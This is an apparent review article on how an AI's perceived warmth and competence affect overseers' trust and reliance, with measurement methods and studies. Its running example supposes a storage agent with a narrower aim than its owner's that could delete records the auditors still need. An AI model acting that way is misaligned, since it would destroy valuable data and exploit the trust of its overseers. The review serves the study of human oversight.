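# How the perceived warmth and competence of AI affect how well overseers calibrate their reliance on it

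## Warmth, competence, trust and reliance: the basic ideas

People form impressions of the AI systems they work with, much as they do of colleagues. Psychologists have long studied two of these impressions, competence and warmth. Competence is the judgement that another party can do what it sets out to do, and warmth is the judgement that it is friendly and means well. Both can affect how readily people accept what an AI system writes, recommends or does, and so whether they accept too much or too little. The subject belongs partly to psychology and partly to human factors, the engineering field that studies how people work with machines.

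For example, a reviewer at a software company might supervise an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little guidance. The agent has been told to cut the company's cloud storage bill. It now sends the reviewer a permission prompt, which is a request for approval, to delete forty old database backups. The message is courteous and well organised. It thanks the reviewer for waiting, lists the backups with their dates and sizes, and gives the monthly saving. The reviewer has approved about thirty earlier requests from the same agent, and none caused trouble.

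Before approving this request, the reviewer needs to know whether the agent can tell an abandoned backup from one that somebody still needs, and whether it is working towards what the company wants, which is a lower bill with nothing of value lost. If the agent aims only to lower the bill, it may treat records that the auditors will need next spring as storage to clear. The thirty good requests are decent evidence of the agent's ability but weaker evidence of its aim, because an agent with the narrower aim would have made the same requests as long as they didn't involve anything valuable. The courtesy of the message doesn't establish either point. Yet the reviewer has to make a single decision, and a general good feeling about the agent may be enough for them to approve the request.

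### The stereotype content model

The best-known theory built on these two questions is about groups of people. *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) argued against treating prejudice as plain dislike. It starts from the idea that people who meet a stranger, or a member of another group, want to know what that person's goals towards them are and how effectively that person will pursue those goals. In the model, warmth is the judgement of the other person's intent, and competence is the judgement of their capability.

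People can rarely observe warmth or competence directly, so the model also describes the cues they use to infer them. They see a group as less warm if it seems to compete with them for jobs, power or resources, and as warmer if it doesn't. They see a group as more competent if it has high status, because they take prestigious jobs, money and education as signs of ability. Fiske and colleagues recognized that people could instead attribute a group's success to luck, inheritance or cheating, but expected them not to, because people tend to see social position as deserved. Ratings from eight American samples, taken together, fitted the predictions about both warmth and competence. Both inferences can be wrong, since a rival may be decent and many people with prestigious jobs are bad at them.

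People can see a group as high on one trait and low on the other, and the model links each of the four combinations to a different emotion. People admire groups they see as both warm and competent, typically their own group and its close allies. They pity groups they see as warm but not competent, and the standard example is the American stereotype of elderly people. In the same set of stereotypes, rich people are envied as competent but not warm, and welfare recipients are held in contempt as neither. *As warm as competent, really?* (Sanrey and Yzerbyt, 2026) summarises later work that added behaviour to the model, in which people tend either to help or to avoid the groups they pity, and either to cooperate with or to fight the groups they envy.

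The mixed combinations are the most interesting for AI because they show that the value of competence depends on the agent's aim. A capable opponent, for example, is worse than an incompetent one. A reviewer who doubts the agent's ability should check its facts, such as whether a backup is really unused, but one who doubts its aim has to ask what the proposal leaves out. Greater competence reduces the first worry but should increase the second, since a capable agent with the wrong aim can do more damage and makes fewer clumsy mistakes for the reviewer to catch.

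People may judge software by its warmth and competence because they carry norms and stereotypes over from social life to machines, usually without noticing. They need not believe that the machine has feelings to do this. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of trust research (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), draws this explanation from a line of work known as "computers are social actors".

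Only parts of the model apply well to AI. Fiske and colleagues studied shared stereotypes, so they asked participants how American society views each group and said explicitly that they were not interested in personal beliefs. An overseer's impression of one particular agent is different from a shared stereotype. The model's emotions also apply less well, since few people envy a chatbot. Its two questions still apply, as does a version of its cues. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, link judgements of warmth to how closely the other party's goals match one's own, and judgements of competence to status and autonomy. If so, an assistant that appears to serve its maker's sales targets should seem cold however nicely it writes, and an agent that works for hours without help should seem competent before anyone has checked its work.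 Studies conflict on which of the two judgements affects trust more.

### Friendliness and intentions

The word "warmth" covers both a person's intentions and how pleasant they are to be with, which later psychologists separated. Warmth is defined as a judgement of intent, but the questionnaire in the first full study by Fiske and colleagues asked how tolerant, warm, good-natured and sincere the members of each group are. Only "sincere" comes close to describing intent, while the other adjectives mostly describe pleasantness.

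Current versions of the theory therefore divide warmth into morality and sociability (also called friendliness). In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, morality concerns the benefit or harm that a person's actions bring to others, and sociability concerns cooperating and forming connections. *Embodied Digital Technologies* considers the same division when applying the model to robots. In Sanrey and Yzerbyt's questionnaire, the friendliness items are "sociable", "friendly" and "warm", and the morality items are "moral", "sincere" and "honest". They also split competence into ability ("capable", "intelligent", "efficient") and assertiveness ("persevering", "determined", "self-confident"). *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions*, however, uses "warmth" only for the friendly and empathetic half of this dimension, so two papers that both report an effect of warmth may have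 measured different things.

Judgments of friendliness and morality, the two halves of warmth, can differ sharply when people judge other people. Sanrey and Yzerbyt asked French respondents what people in general think of autistic people, and the answers combined low friendliness with high morality. Averaging the two would give middling warmth, which describes neither. The two also seem to guide different reactions. In earlier work that Sanrey and Yzerbyt cite, friendliness goes with pleasure and a willingness to interact, and morality with the absence of threat. For someone deciding whether to let an AI agent delete things, judging whether it poses a threat is more useful than judging how pleasant it will be to interact with.

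For an AI system, the two corresponding parts of warmth are perceived intentions and friendliness. Perceived intentions are what a person believes the AI is aiming to do, and whether they believe that serves them. Friendliness is a sociable manner, such as using greetings, praise and emojis. Perceived intentions match the psychologists' "morality" only roughly, since the reviewer could think the storage agent entirely honest and still believe it is pursuing the wrong goal.

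An AI system's manner may be a poor guide to its intentions. A terse agent that answers in fragments may stay strictly within its instructions, while a charming shopping assistant may steer customers towards whatever pays the highest commission. A person's manner and intentions at least come from the same character, but a developer can make a chatbot more effusive by adding a sentence to its instructions, without considering what the chatbot will try to achieve. Only tests of the models can settle whether an effusive manner still indicates anything about accuracy or aims.

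*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential human factors review, raised an old objection to attributing intentions to machines: automation has no intentions of its own and only embodies those of its designers. *Keep Trusting* reports a harsher objection from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. He called the guiding idea of a "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

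Both objections concern what an AI system is, whereas perceived intentions are beliefs about the system, which people can hold even if it has no intentions. Lee and See themselves noted that people may attribute motives to automation as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human traits such as speech. The reviewer's practical worry also doesn't depend on whether "intention" is the right word, because an agent that chooses its own steps can choose them to reach a target its owner never had in mind.

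### Two accounts of trust

Research on trust arrived at a similar set of distinctions by a different route. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, were writing about managers and employees. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person who trusts, and regardless of whether that person can monitor or control it. Three perceptions feed this willingness:

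- Ability is skill within some particular domain. A first-rate analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do one good, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is the belief that the other party sticks to principles one finds acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues argue that ability, benevolence and integrity can each vary without the others, and they use a potential mentor as an example. A mentor who knows the company thoroughly and treats everyone fairly may still put the company first when a junior employee confesses to a mistake. A devoted mentor who doesn't know what to say to whom can seriously harm the employee's career. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) still distinguishes trust based on ability, integrity and benevolence, now for an AI assistant.

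Lee and See were thinking of autopilots, ship navigation and industrial plants. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They name three kinds of information that support trust. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. They match these with ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively, though some of the matches are closer than others.

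| Judgement of the AI | Fiske and colleagues | Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | Competence | Ability | Performance | Competence can be a general impression; ability holds for one domain; performance includes a record of results |
| Perceived intentions | Warmth, as intent | Benevolence | Purpose | Benevolence is goodwill towards a particular person; purpose is the designers' reason for building the system |
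| Friendliness | Warmth, as manner | None | None | A pleasant manner may raise trust, but neither account of trust counts it among the grounds |
| Principles and method | Partly warmth ("sincere") | Integrity | Process | Integrity is about acceptable principles; process is about suitable algorithms |

Purpose probably fits present-day AI least well. Someone who knows what an autopilot was built for very nearly knows what it will try to do. But a large AI model gets much of its behaviour from training, and the result can differ from what its developers wanted, so trusting the developer is different from trusting the system. The reviewer in the storage case, for example, might reasonably trust the company that sells the agent but be unsure whether to trust the agent itself. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows for this by distinguishing competence trust, the belief that an assistant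 has the skills for its job, from alignment trust, the belief that the assistant, its developers or both have the right motives. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, build on this distinction to work out when a user's trust is justified.

Neither account of trust lists friendliness separately, but Lee and See do give manner a role. People who notice that a computer follows a certain etiquette may place it in a familiar category and infer from that how it will perform. If they choose the wrong category, their expectations are wrong too.

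People also reason from one ground of trust to another. Lee and See describe how someone who watches a system perform well can infer how it works, and from that what it is for. People can also reason in the opposite direction. Much of this reasoning is sensible, but it is also how an overseer goes from thirty uneventful approvals to a belief about the storage agent's intentions. Lee and See add that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. If so, a mistaken belief in an agent's good intentions could be hard to correct, because the overseer will tend to excuse the errors that should weaken it.

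### From trust to reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on an AI's output or letting its action proceed. Lee and See place both in a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, but other factors can affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. In the last step, according to Mayer and colleagues, people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, and take the risk only if the trust is greater. The two papers differ on whether trust is better classed as an attitude or an intention, but both distinguish it from the act and place it earlier.

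Reliance can therefore occur without trust. The reviewer might approve the deletion because the storage provider keeps deleted files for thirty days, or because it is six in the evening and fifty more requests are waiting. Trust can also fail to produce reliance, for instance where company rules require a second check on every deletion. A trust questionnaire is thus a poor substitute for a count of what people approved. Mayer and colleagues even treat monitoring as a sign that a person has not taken the risk, so on their view a supervisor who checks every line has hardly relied on anyone.

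An overseer is anyone whose task includes checking, approving or stopping an AI system. The term covers the reviewer in the storage case, an operator watching an automated plant, and an ordinary user deciding whether to follow a chatbot's advice about a tax return. It also covers a bank officer who can overrule an algorithm's decision to refuse a loan, but not the applicant who was refused.

Overseers over-rely on AI when they accept output that is wrong or harmful, and under-rely on it when they reject output that is right. The older human factors terms misuse and disuse mean roughly the same things, and Lee and See give examples of both. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the plane. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran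 aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

Calibrated reliance means accepting, checking or rejecting AI output according to how likely it is to be right and how serious an error would be. Lee and See use "calibration" more narrowly, for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, which leaves out the seriousness of an error. Suppose the storage agent is right 98 times in 100, whatever the job, and the reviewer trusts it equally on every job. If the agent asks to rename some files, the reviewer can reasonably approve the request without checking, but if it asks to delete the only copies of financial records, a two per cent chance of error is a good reason to check the list of files first.

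A well-calibrated overseer will sometimes accept a wrong output, because when errors are rare and easy to undo, checking every output takes more effort than it saves. Accepting one wrong output is an instance of over-reliance, but only a pattern of decisions can show that someone's reliance is badly calibrated.

Misjudging an agent's competence and misjudging its intentions upset calibration in somewhat different ways. An overseer who overrates an agent's ability expects too few mistakes, but those mistakes will often occur in ordinary work, where a track record can expose them. Misjudging the agent's aim is a harder problem, because the bad outputs will be concentrated in cases where that aim differs from what the owner wants. Those cases may be rare, and they may also be the most harmful. An overseer would learn nothing about them from thirty requests to delete backups that really were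 useless.

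## How calibrated reliance is defined and measured

An overseer with some view of an agent's competence and aims still has to decide whether to check its next output. Under calibrated reliance, the overseer accepts the output without checking when the expected loss from accepting it is smaller than the effort of checking. The expected loss is the probability that the output is wrong multiplied by the harm it would do if it were. For example, if the storage agent's requests are right 98 times in 100 and the reviewer needs ten minutes to check one, accepting it unchecked is reasonable as long as a wrong request would take less than 500 minutes (a little over eight hours) to put right.

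This form of the rule assumes that a check catches every error, but few do, and a check is worth only the loss it prevents. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models AI agents that pass work along a chain, and finds that a deeper level of checking is worthwhile only if its extra cost is no more than the extra expected loss it prevents. In that model, checks catch errors inherited from earlier steps but not new ones, so even a check that catches every inherited error has limited value when most errors are new. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also accounts for the effort of redoing the work when a check finds an error. It treats the depth of checking as a choice, since glancing over a result for obvious mistakes takes much less effort than recomputing it or calling in an expert.

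Overseers can also refuse an output. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out when an AI agent should act on something in its memory, verify it first or leave it alone, and the same mathematics applies to a human reviewer. If the check is imperfect, verifying is the best choice only when the stakes are in a middle range. Suppose a request has a one in ten chance of being wrong, refusing it means a loss of 20, and checking it means a loss of 1 and gives the correct verdict nine times in ten. Checking is then the best choice if approving a wrong request would mean a loss of between about 51 and 1,540. If the loss would be smaller, the reviewer should approve without checking. They should refuse without checking if it would be larger, because a request that passes the check still has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being wrong.

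Reliance also depends on a person's time and energy. The simulated users in *PA-User* (2026) accept, verify or discard what they read depending on their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. A reviewer who checks less at the end of a long day may therefore have the same opinion of the agent as in the morning, but find each check more tiring.

### Honest errors and bad aims

The expected loss from accepting an agent's output comes partly from honest errors, where the agent tries to do what its owner wants and fails, and partly from bad aims, where it succeeds at something its owner wouldn't want. Greater competence reduces the expected loss from honest errors but increases the expected loss from bad aims.

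In this hypothetical example, there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent has bad aims, and achieving them would cause a loss of 1,000. If its aims are good, each honest error causes a loss of 10. The less capable version makes honest errors in 10 per cent of its outputs and would achieve bad aims half the time. The more capable version makes honest errors in 2 per cent of its outputs but would achieve bad aims 90 per cent of the time.

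| Source of loss | Less capable agent | More capable agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest errors | 99% × 10% × 10 = 0.99 | 99% × 2% × 10 = 0.20 |
| Bad aims | 1% × 50% × 1,000 = 5.0 | 1% × 90% × 1,000 = 9.0 |
| Total expected loss | about 6.0 | about 9.2 |

If a thorough check costs 8, the overseer should check the more capable agent's output and accept the less capable agent's output unchecked. Most overseers would probably be tempted to do the reverse, because the more capable agent makes 80% fewer errors that they can see.

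With these figures, greater competence lowers the expected loss only if the chance of bad aims is below about one in 500. So it justifies less checking only if the overseer has already established that bad aims are that unlikely. Greater competence also changes which checks are worth making. For the more capable agent, a check that catches only honest errors is worth at most 0.2 per output, while one that reliably exposed bad aims would be worth up to 9.

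A more capable agent may also understand its owner's wishes better, and so be less likely to have bad aims. If the improvement in competence also cut the chance of bad aims from 1 per cent to below about 0.64 per cent, the total expected loss would fall. But the overseer would need separate evidence of that reduction, because a lower rate of honest errors doesn't show that bad aims are less likely.

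### Agreement with right and wrong advice

To measure calibrated reliance, researchers mostly run experiments in which an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. The simplest measures are the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's advice, and the switch fraction, the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and each fraction was reported in eight of them. Neither fraction accounts for whether the AI was right, so a high value could mean good judgement or blind acceptance. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, likewise warns that use, acceptance and delegation do not show calibration without evidence of how trustworthy the system was.

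Counting agreement separately for right and wrong advice measures reliance better than counting all agreement together. Agreement with wrong advice measures over-reliance, and rejection of right advice measures under-reliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, thirteen studies reported the over-reliance measure and eight reported the under-reliance measure.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

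An overseer may accept a lot of wrong output because they are poor at telling right output from wrong (poor discrimination) or because they need very little evidence to accept anything (a low acceptance threshold). Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, offers a way to separate the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses the same approach and lists things that can weaken discrimination, including badly designed interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention.

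In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. A reviewer accepts 76 of the 80 right outputs and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. The developer then gives the AI a friendlier tone, and on a similar set of 100 cases the reviewer accepts 78 right outputs and 16 wrong ones.

| | Before the change of tone | After the change of tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right outputs accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) |
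| Wrong outputs accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct outcomes, if every rejection reverses the outcome | 82 | 82 |
| Discrimination (d-prime) | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Loss, if a wrong acceptance costs 10 and a wrong rejection 1 | 144 | 162 |

The usual measure of discrimination, d-prime, converts each acceptance rate into a position on a standard bell curve and subtracts one from the other. The rates of 95 and 70 per cent become 1.64 and 0.52, a difference of about 1.12. After the change of tone they become 1.96 and 0.84, and the difference is still about 1.12. The reviewer tells right from wrong as well as before but accepts more of both. Accuracy stays at 82 because the two extra right acceptances offset the two extra wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the tone had no effect, although over-reliance has grown.

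Whether this matters depends on how serious each mistake is. If a wrong acceptance counts as a loss of 10 and a wrong rejection as a loss of 1, the total rises from 144 to 162. The reviewer was already far too lenient for such stakes, since rejecting all 100 outputs would have given a loss of only 80. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on how often the AI is right and on the relative seriousness of the two mistakes. At that threshold, the reviewer would accept only about 32 of the right outputs and one or two of the wrong ones, for an expected loss of about 65. Peh and colleagues therefore treat over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes.

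If an AI is equally warm when it is right and when it is wrong, its warmth gives the reviewer no information about which outputs to accept. It might still weaken the reviewer's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones by distracting them. The main effect to look for is therefore a shift in the reviewer's threshold for accepting outputs, which accuracy alone may not show.

Such a shift can look like an improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's advice, and the increase did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The overall score for appropriate reliance still rose by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. When most advice is right, a person who accepts more of it will usually score better.

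These calculations need a lot of data. In the example, two more wrong acceptances out of 20 could easily be chance, so one reviewer and 200 outputs are not enough to support a conclusion. Counts from real work also often contain few known errors. If a reviewer has approved thirty good requests and never seen a bad one, we can't tell how well they distinguish good requests from bad ones.

### Reliance relative to the person's own answer

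Agreement is also ambiguous when a person would have given the same answer without the AI. If someone thinks a hotel review is genuine, hears the AI call it genuine, and turns out to be wrong, a plain count records over-reliance, although the AI didn't change their answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. They keep only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

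- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer.

If a reviewer is at first wrong and the AI right in 20 cases, and the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in 8 of them, relative AI reliance is 40 per cent. If the reviewer is at first right and the AI wrong in another 10 cases, and the reviewer keeps their answer in 7 of them, relative self-reliance is 70 per cent.

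Researchers need to read the two ratios together, because anything that makes people more willing to switch tends to raise the first and lower the second. That happened in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) when explanations of the AI's advice included examples. High self-reliance can also mislead when read alone. In one experiment, participants who saw advice without explanations kept their right answers 72 per cent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues, who ran the experiment, take this as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched to right advice in only 30 per cent of cases, barely more than the 28 per cent in which they switched to wrong advice. They were reluctant to change their minds at all and hardly distinguished right advice from wrong.

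*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of this pattern across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34 per cent of cases where it was right and 20 per cent where it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a d-prime of only about 0.43. The AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases, so on average people would have done better to follow it more often, even if they got no better at spotting its errors.

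Relative measures, however, leave out every case in which the AI confirmed the person's first answer, so they can't detect people who would have found their own mistake if the AI hadn't agreed with them. They also require a first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed obtained through a procedure with two or more steps. A reviewer who gets a permission prompt seldom has an independent answer ready, so acceptance rates for right and wrong requests are easier to apply to that kind of oversight.

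### Separating two kinds of loss

All the measures so far judge a decision by whether the AI turned out to be right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can lead to contradictions. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, it seems the person should have relied on it more. Yet in several such experiments, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance. Scoring by outcome also treats a near toss-up between the person and the AI the same as a case where one was much more likely to be right.

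Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the AI and the person are each to be right, given the information available in each case. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which someone follows the AI. A person over-relies if their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower.

Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions. Given the available information, the AI is 90 per cent likely to be right in 60 of them and 30 per cent likely to be right in the other 40. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the first group and the reviewer in the second, and gets 82 right on average. The actual reviewer follows the AI 80 times, 50 in the first group and 30 in the second, and gets 62 right on average. Someone who followed the AI in the 80 cases where it was most likely to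 be right would average 74.

The reviewer therefore gets 20 fewer answers right than the ideal decision-maker. Eight of those 20 are reliance loss, from following the AI too often, and twelve are discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the ideal decision-maker's gain over always or never following the AI, whichever does better. Here always following it does better, with 66 right answers, so the gain is 16 and the two losses become 0.5 and 0.75.

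Separating how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it on the right questions can change what a researcher recommends. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law school admission questions in which the original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped very little. People followed the AI too much in this experiment and too little in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, but discrimination was poor in both.

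The method's weakness is that researchers have to estimate the ideal decision-maker's performance from the experiment's own data. With long texts or pictures, almost every case is unique, so researchers can end up crediting the ideal decision-maker with knowledge that nobody could have had. Guo and colleagues also calculated a more cautious estimate, which confirmed their conclusions.

### What trust questionnaires can show

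Questionnaires are much easier to run than these methods, and they do measure the attitudes people report towards a system. But using them to measure calibration is a problem.

The questions often mix competence with intentions, which is part of the problem. Schemmer and colleagues averaged participants' agreement with four statements, including that the AI can provide "reliable support" and that it keeps the participant's "best interests in mind". Answers to the four were closely correlated, which usually counts in a scale's favour. But the average can't show whether a sceptical participant doubts the AI's ability or its aims, and those doubts call for different checks.

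Trust scores only partly predict behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on an AI correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed its advice, which explains about 18 per cent of the differences between people. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed earlier research on automation and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Behaviour can also change when trust barely changes. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, but average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

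One reason for the gap is that a questionnaire usually collects one general opinion, while reliance consists of many decisions about particular outputs. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists the automation's accuracy, task difficulty and earlier experience alongside trust as influences on how much people depend on automation that is always present.

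Even a perfect correlation between trust and acceptance wouldn't show that either was justified, because people who trusted the AI more might accept more of both its right and its wrong advice. There is also no way to compare a trust score of 5 out of 7 with an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game that puts reliance and capability on similar scales. Players choose what share of a sorting job to give to a robot that can handle 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces. The robot can be too slow but never sorts a piece wrongly, so the game can't test whether players would notice a wrong output.

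Measuring behaviour doesn't help either if the task has no correct answer. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, had 407 people decide on the budget for a fictional flood barrier, first after reading expert advice and again after talking to an AI assistant that argued against the experts. The task was designed so that neither side was correct, so participants who changed their decision had deferred to the AI but can't be said to have over-relied on it. The study is still useful evidence about persuasion and about the gap between trust and behaviour, since participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more without trusting it more.

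Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a design that can detect both over-reliance and under-reliance. They showed each of 199 participants a chatbot's answers to six factual questions, three answered correctly and three incorrectly, and counted agreement with correct and incorrect answers separately. They also recorded the websites people visited, so they could measure whether participants checked the answers.

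The high share of wrong answers makes errors easy to study, but the resulting rate of over-reliance may not apply elsewhere. Suppose accepting a wrong output and rejecting a right one are equally bad. If the AI is right half the time, the earlier reviewer with a d-prime of 1.12 does best by accepting about 29 per cent of its wrong outputs. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer does best by accepting about 75 per cent of them, because a stricter reviewer would reject too many right outputs. The wrong answers in such an experiment are also isolated factual mistakes, spread at random over the questions, unlike the harmful outputs of an agent with bad aims.

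## Surveys, ratings and money games: which judgement goes with trust

People readily rate AI systems for warmth and competence, and they seem to use cues much like those in the stereotype content model. *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023) reports nine studies of systems including smart vacuum cleaners, virtual assistants, chess programs and video recommenders. Participants saw a system as warmer when it pursued interests that matched people's own, and as more competent when it worked independently of human oversight.

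Using an AI's independence as a cue to its competence can mislead overseers, because how independently a system works depends largely on what its owner permits. An agent could seem competent simply because nobody had set up permission prompts for it. Overseers who then checked it less would be treating somebody else's decision as evidence of skill.

People who use large language models rate them well on both warmth and competence. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models*, asked 207 Chinese-speaking users to rate the models they had used and most of the people they had met. On a seven-point scale, users rated the models about as warm as people (5.11 versus 5.06) and more competent (5.16 versus 4.81). When users described the models in their own words, the odds that a word concerned competence were 2.9 times the odds that it concerned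 warmth. Their warmth words were mostly about morality, with few about sociability.

In a separate task, 219 users rated how well 49 adjectives described language models, and their ratings of "patient" correlated with their ratings of competence. Patience suggests warmth in a person, but users may see it as a programmed feature in software. If so, they already discount some apparent warmth.

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They used language models to score the 11,790 usable metaphors for warmth, competence and human-likeness. The warmth score rose by 41 per cent over the period and the human-likeness score by 34 per cent. Together, the metaphors and scores explained about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. People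 who called AI a "thief", for instance, tended to trust it less.

The 41 per cent rise is in a score computed from wording, not in the number of people who think AI means well, and the data end more than two years ago. The direction of the change still matters for oversight, because if warmth makes people trust AI more, overseers may have become more trusting for reasons unrelated to whether the systems improved.

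### A survey of trust in China

People who see AI in general as warmer or more competent also tend to trust it more, and the link is slightly stronger for warmth. *Warmth, Competence, and the Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,187 adults across mainland China in autumn 2023. It measured trust with eight statements, including "I am willing to allow AI to make all decisions", and also measured 19 factors that might affect trust, such as privacy protection, transparency and familiarity with AI. Average trust was 3.15 on a five-point scale, just above the midpoint.

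Of the 19 factors, warmth correlated most strongly with trust (0.63), followed by competence (0.60). Together they accounted for 47 per cent of the differences in trust between respondents, while all 19 factors accounted for only 57 per cent.

However, warmth's lead is small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences that a factor can account for by itself, which is about 40 per cent for warmth and 36 per cent for competence. Together they account for only 47 per cent, so about 28 percentage points are common to both and can't be assigned to either from the survey. Of the rest, about 11 points are unique to warmth and about 8 to competence.

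The overlap exists because respondents who saw AI as warm tended to see it as competent too (a correlation of 0.58). Some may have had good grounds for both beliefs, but a favourable impression can also spread from one rating to another, which psychologists call a halo effect. Experiments that varied only one of the two traits show signs of this. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?* (Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues, 2021), people watched videos in which only a robot's skill and human-likeness differed, and those who rated the robot as more competent also tended to rate it as warmer (a correlation of 0.44). But in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), making an AI manager's face look more or less competent changed its warmth ratings only when the face was male.

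Halo effects make it risky to conclude much from a small difference between two correlations. They can also lead an overseer who thinks well of an agent's work to think well of its aims.

Two further results from the Chinese survey suggest that respondents understood warmth mainly as good intentions. Those who thought AI protects privacy, is transparent and is accountable trusted it more, and perceived warmth accounted for more of this statistical link than perceived competence did. A company that protects people's data shows some regard for their interests, whether or not its chatbot has a friendly manner. The link between competence and trust was also somewhat stronger among people who saw AI as warm. This makes sense if warmth means good intentions, because ability is more valuable in a system meant to serve the user's interests.

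The survey can't show whether seeing AI as well-meaning leads people to trust it or whether people who already trust AI describe it more kindly. Respondents were judging AI in general, and someone may be wary of AI as a whole but trust the program they use every day.

### Ratings of a chatbot

Experiments can separate cause from effect, because the researchers decide how warm and how competent the AI is. For *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) recruited 133 people from the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles area. They excluded 18, nearly all for technical problems, which left 115, most of them young. Of these, 58 had talked to chatbots that varied in warmth and competence, and 57 to chatbots that varied in empathy.

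The chatbots all ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. They were instructed in writing to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and of competence, which gave nine combinations. Each of the 58 participants talked to every combination twice, for 18 interactions, about one assigned topic (biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships). After each pair of interactions, they rated the chatbot on several seven-point scales. The table gives the average change in rating from the minimal to the maximal level of each trait.

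| Rating | Effect of competence | Effect of warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | +2.31 | +0.60 |
| Usefulness | +3.02 | +0.53 |
| Similarity to the participant | +0.77 | +1.03 |
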